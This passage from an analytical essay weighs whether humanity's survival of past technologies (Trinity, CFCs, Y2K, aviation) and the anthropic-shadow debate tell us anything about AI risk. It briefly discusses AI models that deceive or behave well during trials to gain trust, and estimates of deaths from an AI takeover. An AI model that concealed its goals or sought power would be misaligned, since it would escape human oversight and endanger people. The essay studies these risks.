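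They could learn more from records of how people made the decisions. Suppose careful civilizations go ahead without the key measurement in 5% of such cases, and reckless ones do so in 50%. One documented case of going ahead without it would then favor recklessness by ten to one. These percentages are invented, and the urgency of the war makes Trinity a poor sample of how people usually behave. Still, one well-documented decision could be better evidence of a civilization's habits than its survival of ten such decisions.

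How worrying the example is depends on the 1% risk it assumes, which does not come from any of the historical cases. If each decision carried a risk of three in a million, ten of them would add up to 0.003%, and a civilization could keep taking such risks for a very long time. The argument therefore needs evidence from the historical cases of how much doubt there really was.

### Whether the checks worked

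Bethe told Horgan that by the time of the Trinity test he was completely certain the air would not ignite, and that his one worry was that the initiator, which he had helped design, might fail. Defenders of the survival record can make a strong case that Trinity was not a lucky escape. Teller raised the danger himself three years before the test, Bethe checked it at once, Konopinski checked it again, and later experiments showed that their assumptions had been too pessimistic. On this view, competent people investigated a danger and correctly dismissed it.

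That is mostly right about the physics, though the checking had gaps. If Bethe was correct that Compton never saw the calculations, one of the project's most senior scientists was still worried about something his colleagues had ruled out. The case for safety also did not convince the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, who was not a nuclear physicist. In March 1946 he worried that an underwater test might set off fusion in the sea, and wrote that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

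Germany's nuclear program faced a similar question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue out of control, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Burning the atmosphere was physically impossible, but only the Americans are known to have done the work to find that out.

The other cases give the defenders less support. At Bravo, the check on the yield worked but the check on the fallout failed. Nobody checked CFCs before products containing them went on sale, and scientists found the problem in time partly because chlorine is so much weaker than bromine at destroying ozone. Bethe could rule out ignition because Teller had named a specific danger and well-understood physics set a limit on it. A similar check for AI would need a limit on what a system could do that held even if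 the system's builders were badly wrong about what they had not yet measured.

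## Survival through effort rather than low danger

Earth still has its ozone layer, and the world's computers mostly went on working in January 2000. Both facts belong to the survival record, but people had worked for years to bring them about. The danger a technology would pose if nobody took steps against it is its intrinsic hazard. Mitigation is deliberate action that lowers the danger, such as treaties, safety engineering or restricted release. The danger that people actually live with depends on both:

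observed danger = intrinsic hazard × share of it that mitigation fails to stop

A mild hazard that people barely manage can therefore produce the same record as a severe one that they manage very well:

| | Mild hazard, weak mitigation | Severe hazard, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hazard per technology | 2% | 50% |
| Share that mitigation fails to stop | 50% | 2% |
| Observed danger | 1% | 1% |
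| Chance that ten such technologies all pass safely | 90% | 90% |
| Danger if mitigation lets through another 10 percentage points | 1.2% | 6% |
| Danger with no mitigation | 2% | 50% |

Ten safe technologies are equally probable in both columns, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The difference appears only when people relax.

Defenders of the survival record can reply that they don't need to tell the columns apart. If the next technology has the same intrinsic hazard and gets the same care as the earlier ones, the danger is 1% in both cases, and the record supports that figure directly. This is correct, but the forecast then depends on the care continuing. Finding out how much it depends on care requires evidence from outside the record, about what happened where people took less care or what would have happened if they had taken none.

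### The ozone layer without a treaty

Scientists can calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without regulation. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

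Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, thought it unlikely that 3% growth in emissions would have continued until the middle of the century, because governments would have acted as the damage mounted. The 67% is therefore an estimate of the intrinsic hazard and a poor guide to what would have happened if the negotiators had failed in 1987. For a closer comparison, they combined the same growth rate with the actual weather up to 2013. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by then, and a second deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

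There is good reason to trust these models. When Chipperfield and colleagues ran their model with the chemicals actually in the air, it closely reproduced the ozone that satellites had measured. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* describes a separate check, in which researchers compared model results with ultraviolet measurements from 17 places between the Arctic and the South Pole. The measurements from 1996 to 2018 matched the results for a world with the treaty. Without the treaty, the ultraviolet index would have risen by up to 20% between 1996 and 2020 in the latitudes where most people live, according to *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*.

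Ozone depletion was a serious hazard that people managed well. These studies show that anyone who judged CFCs by the present state of the ozone layer would badly underestimate how dangerous they were. The studies mostly describe the harm in terms of sunburn and skin cancer, so they don't show that humanity escaped extinction.

The work of repairing the ozone layer also isn't finished. The United Nations weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, warned of unexpected new emissions of several chemicals. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions from ozone-destroying raw materials, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

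### The year-2000 repairs

Many early programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Organizations worldwide spent roughly $300 billion to $500 billion finding and fixing such dates, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there would have been none anyway.

The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger of Y2K in print before 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argued that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy started late and repaired only critical systems, much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small businesses everywhere waited, but none of them suffered much. Quiggin thought most organizations should have fixed their computers as they failed.

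This is the right kind of test because it compares places that made different amounts of effort. Suppose American repairs stopped 95% of serious failures and Italian ones only 50%. Italy should then have had ten times as many serious failures per computer. It plainly didn't, which suggests that there were few to stop.

The comparison has two flaws, however. One is that Italy did more than its reputation suggests. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives spending in 1999 per telephone line as $195 for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much technology each country had. Martyn Thomas, who quoted the figures, is a software engineer who had led Deloitte's international work on the problem.

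The other flaw is that repairs in one country protected others. Suppliers corrected software that they sold worldwide. Automated tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents, so late starters could catch up cheaply. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bugs' Bite Wasn't Worse*, a news report reprinted by the Cult Education Institute, says that Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy. Quiggin replied that if Italy could safely rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done so too. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but it doesn't show that the repairs could have been skipped everywhere.

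Tests before 2000, in which engineers set clocks forward, are better evidence because they measured the intrinsic hazard directly. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers could not read the date, so they shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. But such faults were uncommon in some kinds of equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates, and about three of those had a problem. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, noted that the predicted failure rate for chips built into equipment had fallen from 2–3% to 0.001% by late 1999. The committee still judged that the $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary.

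The evidence suggests that the repairs prevented many expensive failures, but that civilization was never close to collapse. Some of the money spent on the repairs was wasted. According to Barton in the New Zealand Herald, the research company IDC blamed hype for $70 billion of the spending, a little over a fifth of its worldwide estimate. Not all of the failures that got through were trivial. Thomas describes a British hospital system that miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, so more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

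### Precautions that people later lifted

Genetic engineering began with a precaution that now looks stricter than necessary. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. For the riskier experiments, they wanted researchers to use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

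The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years. By then researchers had tested some of the fears about this research. They put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that effort saved humanity from a severe hazard. But nobody could have learned this from the clean record of the mid-1970s, because scientists were avoiding the experiments in question. They learned it by testing the danger under containment and then loosening the rules in steps. If people remove a precaution gradually and nothing happens, the observed danger moves closer to the intrinsic hazard, and they can see how large that hazard is.

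The US government once limited exports of encryption software because the software might help criminals, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. After courts and officials rolled back the rules, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Precautions can do a lot of harm, and someone who credits every safe outcome to a precaution will never find out which precautions to drop.

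### Learning from crashes

Aviation became safe mostly through changes made after accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other and killed 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened it. Manufacturers then changed their designs. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimates that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell about fortyfold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

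Aviation is the strongest example of a technology that people made safe by trial and error, and LeCun had this history in mind when he compared AI to turbojets. The method works if the failures are small enough to learn from. Suppose a technology becomes safe after twenty serious failures. If each failure has a 0.1% chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of surviving all twenty is 98%. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of surviving them all is 36%. No single air crash could have ended civilization, so we cannot tell from aviation's record which figure is right for AI.

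### Two ways to read the record

Optimists conclude from such cases that societies notice dangers and fix them. LeCun has said that if people realize an AI system isn't safe, they won't build it. For that to work, people must recognize the danger beforehand, which they failed to do with CFCs and the Comet, and everyone capable of building the system must decide not to.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more developed version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from harms that nobody predicted, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. In their later essay, they point to computer worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers responded by improving their products, patching them faster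 and paying people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find far more software flaws than humans could have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

On the other reading, we survived past technologies because people worried about the dangers and worked to reduce them, so citing that survival to dismiss worry discourages the effort that produced it. According to Newsday, John Koskinen, who coordinated the American year-2000 effort, testified that he knew of nobody working on it who thought they had not avoided a major risk of systemic failure. Thomas complains that people now use the episode to argue for ignoring experts on other threats, such as climate change. Dismissing worry can be dangerous when a hazard is severe and well managed. In the table above, letting another ten percentage points of the hazard through raises the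 danger from 1% to 6%.

But it is too easy to credit worry for disasters that didn't happen. Quiggin observed that a manager who recommended repairs ran little risk of blame, because if nothing failed, the manager could credit the repairs. Koskinen's colleagues were not neutral judges of their own work. Crediting effort is as much a guess as crediting low danger unless there is evidence besides the lack of a catastrophe, such as the ozone models or the tests with the clocks set forward.

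Optimists can also answer that safety does not depend on everyone staying frightened. Few passengers worry about metal fatigue, yet airlines still inspect for it. An article in Lawfare lists the layers of American aviation rules, which cover the approval of new aircraft, pilot qualifications, maintenance, passenger behavior and landing sites. Once such routines exist, the public can relax without much harm. Dismissing worry is riskier when people are still building a technology's safety routines.

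### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Circumstances helped considerably in past successes, including the fact that harm was visible early. The Year 2000 problem was already causing errors in 1992, when an American school invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was on file as "88". The ozone hole appeared over Antarctica, and crashed aircraft left wreckage to examine.

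AI has given early warnings too. Leading models have already shown some deception, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an engineering problem. They argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail and be redesigned. These trials should catch clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well to gain trust would pass them, so the argument depends on whether people can detect that kind of deception. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can, partly because examiners can look inside the system and use other AI to help.

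Even visible harm can be hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually tell that a product failed, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

People also had time to act. The CFC treaty came in 1987, thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and programmers could have known about the year-2000 deadline decades ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly in work where mistakes matter, which would give regulators time to respond to accidents. However, they concede in a later essay that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it.

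The ability to reverse mistakes helped make aviation safer more than it helped protect the ozone layer. An airline can ground a fleet in an afternoon, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. With AI, whether a mistake can be reversed depends largely on how a company releases a model. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

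A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so few factories had to change under the treaty. AI is similar in that only a few companies build the most capable systems, and the chips they need are scarce. But the methods are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a ban on more powerful AI would also require worldwide agreement, even though every developer would still want the benefits. They suggest using accidents to win support for a ban, which would work only if serious but survivable accidents happened first.

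The biggest difference between AI and the earlier cases may be that AI has no cheap substitute. Refrigerator makers needed a gas that cooled, not one that affected ozone, so they could switch to another gas. With AI, the useful ability is often the dangerous one, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people fix them or break in. Even Quiggin accepted that ordinary software could be completely repaired for the year-2000 problem, though at great expense, but nobody has a comparable repair for an AI with the wrong goals.

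The conditions therefore hold reasonably well for ordinary AI accidents, less well for misuse, and least well for a capable system that conceals what it is trying to do.

### Restricted release and state laws

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. In an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

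Optimists can fairly cite this as a case of a company noticing a danger before it did any harm, which CFC manufacturers failed to do. But the restriction was voluntary, and it came from the kind of worry that optimists often call excessive. It was also brief, since on June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and power grids also need help with their defenses. They say American governments have done little to build the resilience they recommend, so the best-known advocates of resilience don't claim that it will happen by itself.

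State governments have begun to require some precautions. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report problems. New York's takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois has gone furthest, with what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

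These laws support the optimists' claim that governments can act before a catastrophe, but they came too late to explain why there was none before 2026. Either the companies' own precautions were enough, or the systems were not very dangerous. Because the audits have not yet begun, the record so far can't show how well they will work.

If no wave of cyberattacks follows Mythos, people will probably disagree about why, as they did about Y2K. Some will say that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, and others that the restriction worked. A better test would come if another developer released an open-weight model with similar abilities and no safeguards. Even then, a year without a wave of attacks would not settle the question, because the organizations in Project Glasswing may have used their head start to repair software that everyone relies on, much as American Y2K repairs helped protect Italy.

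## Whether extinction hides itself from the record

No list of past technologies could ever include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write the list. An observation selection effect is a limit on what evidence people can see, which arises because they must exist in order to see it. Some scientists and philosophers think this effect makes survival worthless as evidence about extinction. Their argument runs:

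1. If past technologies were safe, everyone who looks back will find that humanity survived them.
2. If past technologies were very dangerous, everyone who looks back will still find that humanity survived them.
3. Therefore, finding that humanity survived is no evidence that the technologies were safe.

If this is right, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and surviving a million deadly technologies would be no more informative than surviving one. The earlier calculations about three or five survivals would be irrelevant.

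### The anthropic shadow

Scientists first applied the argument to natural disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gives people "a false sense of security" about how rare planet-destroying events are. Even if something sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, they wrote, any observers would find themselves in a place that had been lucky so far.

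*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the general version of this argument. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could discover, because they would have left no observers. Geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, however often such asteroids strike.

Their main example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have come close to wiping out humanity 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive on five of them. That leaves 55 planets with people, and on five of these, or one in 11, people find an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is one in two,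 5.5 times as high.

If *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the general formula is:

true chance ÷ share of survivors who find an eruption = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They made an exception for dangers that people can measure another way, such as by counting asteroids.

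Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards. The online essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses their argument to defend predictions of doom in general, including those about AI. It answers Ryan Briggs, who had compared warnings about AI to religious prophecies, which have always failed. The essay replies that anyone counting failed prophecies must live in a world that didn't end, so people are bound to underestimate the risk. It adds, "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

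The essay's conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If survival is no evidence either way, it gives nobody a reason to raise an estimate of the risk. The shadow also hides very little except extinction. Ladish put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would kill everyone below 1%, so *Q* is at least 99%. If *P* is again 50%, the factor is at most 1.005. Even someone who accepts the whole argument can therefore treat the decades without a nuclear war as almost ordinary evidence about how likely such wars are.

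### Nets and centenarians

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts that nobody could find a fatal catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this matters. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that whether they could have had other evidence makes no difference in itself.

His first example seems to favor the other side. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes, and every fish she catches is longer than six inches. She has learned almost nothing about small fish, because they would have slipped through. Survivors who find no fatal catastrophe in their past seem to be in the same position.

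But suppose that someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, and that Sarah knows this. The size of the holes is now strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in the first case either, but there the size of the holes gave her no evidence about the pond.

The same thing happens with people. If David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of them will have died of a heart attack before 100. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he could have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy, just as a collector of false alarms can always find more. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence for the diet.

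Humanity's survival is therefore evidence of safety unless something guaranteed that there would be survivors, and a technology that could kill everyone does not guarantee that.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas tests whether a survivor's position is special by imagining two observers. Jack lives on Earth, where each generation risks an eruption that could kill everyone. Jill lives on Mars, which has no such danger, and knows as much about Earth's history as Jack does. An eruption that killed everyone on Earth would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's, so she could have seen one.

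Jill can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack can too, because they know all the same facts, including that both of them exist. The only difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", and neither fact is evidence about volcanoes. If they compared notes by radio, neither could give the other a reason to change their estimate.

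The same reasoning applies to inventions. Suppose that each extinction-capable technology kills everyone with chance *p*, and that Jill watches Earth develop five of them and survive. The chance of surviving all five is 95% if *p* is 1% and 3% if *p* is 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 30. If Jill began with even odds between these two values, she should now be 97% confident that *p* is 1%. Jack has the same evidence about *p* and should be equally confident.

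Counting the surviving Earths gives the same result. Suppose there are 1,000 Earths, half with a *p* of 1% and half with a *p* of 50%. After five technologies, about 475 of the safer Earths still have people, and about 16 of the dangerous ones do. Everyone alive looks back on a record with no extinctions, as the argument for the shadow says. But 97% of the surviving Earths are safer ones, so a survivor who guesses that *p* is 1% will usually be right. The argument's second premise is true, but it leaves out how few people would survive to look back if the technologies were very dangerous.

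Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, uses an example with two guns to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger at their own head, survives, and has to play again with either gun. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for players who switch. The player therefore has a reason to keep the same gun, which would not be true if survival were no evidence.

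Similarly, suppose a preacher says there is a 99.9% chance the world will end on Tuesday. If the shadow argument were sound, people who woke up on Wednesday would have no more reason to doubt the preacher than they had on Monday.

### Why the factor of 5.5 does not correct the estimate

The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is correct, so it can look as if survivors ought to multiply their estimates by it. Thomas explains why they shouldn't with three claims:

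- (A) Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- (B) Once we take survival as given, the number of such events in the record is evidence that they are more common than the record suggests.
- (C) These two effects cancel out, so the record as a whole supports a rate close to the one people observe.

To see the cancellation, suppose Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity had a 10% chance of surviving. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11, as simple counting gives, or one in two, as the factor of 5.5 would suggest.

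| Evidence | Which chance of eruption it favors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 281 |
| The survivors find exactly one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 |

The case for the correction rests entirely on the middle row. If the chance is one in two, survivors will find an average of one eruption in 11 periods, which is what Jack found. If the chance is one in 11, they will find an average of only one in 101 periods, because the worlds with more eruptions mostly have no survivors. Someone who looked only at this row would therefore prefer one in two. But humanity would hardly ever survive 11 periods if the chance were that high, and this evidence far outweighs the evidence in the middle row. Together, the ratios favor the simple count by 72 to 1.

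Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake by trusting a negative test without considering how likely the disease was to begin with. The factor of 5.5 is correct for predicting what survivors will find if the chance of an eruption is known to be 50%. Jack, however, knows what survivors found and wants to work out the chance.

### Whether existing counts as evidence

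A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* illustrated the objection with a coin and a tile. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and whenever it lands heads, they might paint a blue tile red. People whose tile is still blue will have seen fewer heads, on average, than the coin's bias would suggest. They should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because a blue tile is a sign that heads are rare. The reader asked why finding oneself alive is any different from finding a blue tile.

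The essayist answered that people can see a red tile, but nobody can observe being dead. Most of the dispute is about this answer. The anthropic shadow follows only if people treat their own existence as guaranteed, so that it needs no explanation and favors no hypothesis. One of Crisford's readers defended something close to this, arguing that creatures that can live only under a blue sky should take the blue sky for granted when they estimate the danger. The reader later withdrew the argument.

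Thomas finds the same step in a 2019 study of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which favors an extinction risk of one in 100 million a year over one of about one in 14,000 by a factor of a million. But perhaps a species needs 200,000 years to produce anyone who can study its past, in which case every such person will find a long and safe history. If we take it for granted that such people would appear, the factor drops to one, so the long history favors neither estimate. Thomas replies that we can't take this for granted, because such people appear only if the species survives that long, which is much more likely if the risk is low.

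Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever actually lives. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who might have lived. The second rule makes a person's own existence evidence for a world with many people, since more of the people who might have lived do live in such a world.

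A small example shows how each rule treats a survived invention. Suppose it is equally likely that powerful technologies are all harmless or that each has a 50% chance of killing everyone. One generation lives before the first such technology, a second lives between the first and the second, and a third lives after both. The generations are of equal size, and each exists only if humanity has survived that far. The probability each rule gives to "harmless" is:

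| | First generation | Second generation, after one survival |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 50% | 67% |
| Self-indication | 50% | 67% |
| Self-sampling | 32% | 62% |

Self-indication gives the same estimate of the risk as an outside observer would reach. Self-sampling starts with a higher estimate because of the doomsday argument. If humanity will die out soon, a large share of all the people who ever live will live early, so finding oneself in the first generation is evidence that extinction is near. Survival is evidence of safety under both rules, but it changes the self-sampling estimate the most, because reaching the second generation also removes part of the reason for the higher starting estimate.

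Some people accept the gloomier estimate. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of the doomsday argument and concludes that the risk of a global catastrophe is more than 0.2% a year, or at least 18% over a century. It also argues that self-indication, which favors universes with larger populations, can't be used to avoid this conclusion. Anyone convinced by this has a reason for pessimism, but it is based on our position among all the people who will ever live, not on the fact that extinction would leave no one to record it.

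Similar reasoning can also make the risk look tiny. The writer Freddie deBoer argued that a human lifetime is such a small part of 300,000 years of human existence that nobody should expect an apocalypse in their own. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this argument works for asteroids, which strike at random times, but that dangerous technologies come with technical progress. He estimated that about 20% of all such progress, measured by proportional growth in the world economy, had happened during deBoer's life. The choice between measuring in years and in economic growth matters here for the same reason it did in counting draws from Bostrom's urn.

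Crisford found one set of assumptions under which the anthropic shadow returns. A great many inhabited planets must share the same unknown level of danger, and people must apply self-sampling only to observers at their own stage of history. Every observer in that group has survived, whether the danger is high or low, so survival is no evidence about the danger. The result no longer holds if the group also includes people who lived earlier, and it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens with a different history. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument because it depends on exactly which observers one counts. Crisford points out that the same objection applies to the anthropic shadow, which Bostrom helped to introduce.

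Thomas doesn't rely on either assumption. He thinks someone who knows the chance of an event should have that much confidence in it, as people do with coin tosses, without imagining that they have forgotten who they are. He admits this is controversial. But those who reject it need a different rule that makes Jack's evidence weaker than Jill's, and the one Crisford found is hard to justify.

### How much the dispute changes

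For particle colliders, it hardly matters whether we count our survival as evidence. The main reason to think colliders are safe is that natural cosmic-ray collisions have not destroyed the Earth, but Ćirković and colleagues objected that nobody would be here if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore relied on the Earth having formed rather late in the history of the universe. If collisions often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They calculated, at 95% confidence, that such disasters happen in any given place less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas counts survival as evidence and gets 4.5 billion years. Since natural collisions should cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, the danger from colliders is negligible on either figure.

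Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally apply to man-made disasters such as nuclear war or engineered disease. For these, people have only a short record of survival. Thomas's claim that the true rate is probably close to the observed rate holds only after many trials. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, its chance of heads is almost certainly close to zero, but after only five tails in a row, that chance could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

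Take again the person whose prior amounts to having seen one catastrophe in ten trials. If the anthropic shadow were real, their estimate would stay at 10% however many extinction-capable technologies humanity survived. If Thomas is right, 100 survivals would lower it to 0.9%. Humanity has survived five such technologies on a generous count, which would lower the estimate by about a third. The dispute matters more to someone who starts at 90%, but even after five survivals they would still expect the next such technology to kill everyone.

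## Whether an AI catastrophe would leave observers

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back, but an AI that destroyed humanity might still be running afterward, with detailed records of what it had done. Other AI catastrophes would leave human survivors.

### Who would be left

| What happens | Who could look back on it | Is its absence ordinary evidence for people today? |
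|---|---|---|
| Many people die and others survive | Human survivors | Yes |
| People live but lose control | People, if they recognize what happened | Yes, though weaker |
| People die out and AI minds remain | AI minds | Disputed; it depends on whether AI minds count as observers |
| Nothing is left | Nobody on Earth | Disputed |

The disputes in the last two rows arise only for people who think the absence of a catastrophe can't be evidence unless the catastrophe would have left observers. Anyone who accepts Teruji Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow can answer "yes" in every row.

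We can only guess how often an AI takeover would leave human observers. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of humanity would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. An AI indifferent to people would probably kill them as a side effect of covering the planet with industry. But sparing them would probably delay it by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough for it to spare them.

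If Greenblatt is right that three in four AI takeovers would leave human survivors, the anthropic shadow is small even for those who believe in it. If the chance of a takeover in some period were 50%, that true chance would be 1.17 times the share of surviving populations with a takeover in their past, compared with 5.5 times in the Toba example.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks a superintelligence would kill either very few people or nearly all of them. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He puts the chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity at 63%, and the chance that it kills between 1% and 99% at 8%. The other 29% covers extinction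 and a future in which a tiny remnant lives in something like a zoo. Those survivors might know only as much history as the AI chose to teach them, so survivors are not always useful witnesses.

An AI catastrophe could also leave neither people nor working machines. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests that AI in military decision-making could set off a nuclear war that destroyed both. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) imagines populations shrinking to nothing and the machines, which never became conscious, ceasing to work once nobody is there to use them.

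### Which minds count

*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (Schneider, 2013) defines an observer as any conscious agent. People who reason about their own existence compare themselves with every observer similar enough that they could have been that observer instead. An AI might have no experiences, and so not be an observer, or it might be too unlike a person to be included in the comparison.

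Imagine two universes that are equally probable beforehand, each with 1,000 planets whose inhabitants have built powerful AI. In the safe universe, the builders are still alive on all 1,000. In the dangerous one, AI has killed the builders on 900 planets, leaving only artificial minds there, while the builders on the other 100 have had no trouble. Every planet has the same total number of minds, whether biological or artificial.

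Someone now discovers that they are a biological being on a planet with no takeover in its history. An outsider who picked a planet at random and found its builders alive would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the safe universe, and so would be 91% confident in it. The person on the planet may reach a different figure, depending on whether they reason as if picked from everyone who might have lived (self-indication) or only from those who actually do (self-sampling):

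| Rule | Confidence in the safe universe if only biological minds count | If AI minds count too |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 91% | 91% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 85% | 91% |
| Self-sampling from those alive after powerful AI | 50% | 91% |

The middle row assumes that each planet had as many people before powerful AI as it has minds afterwards.

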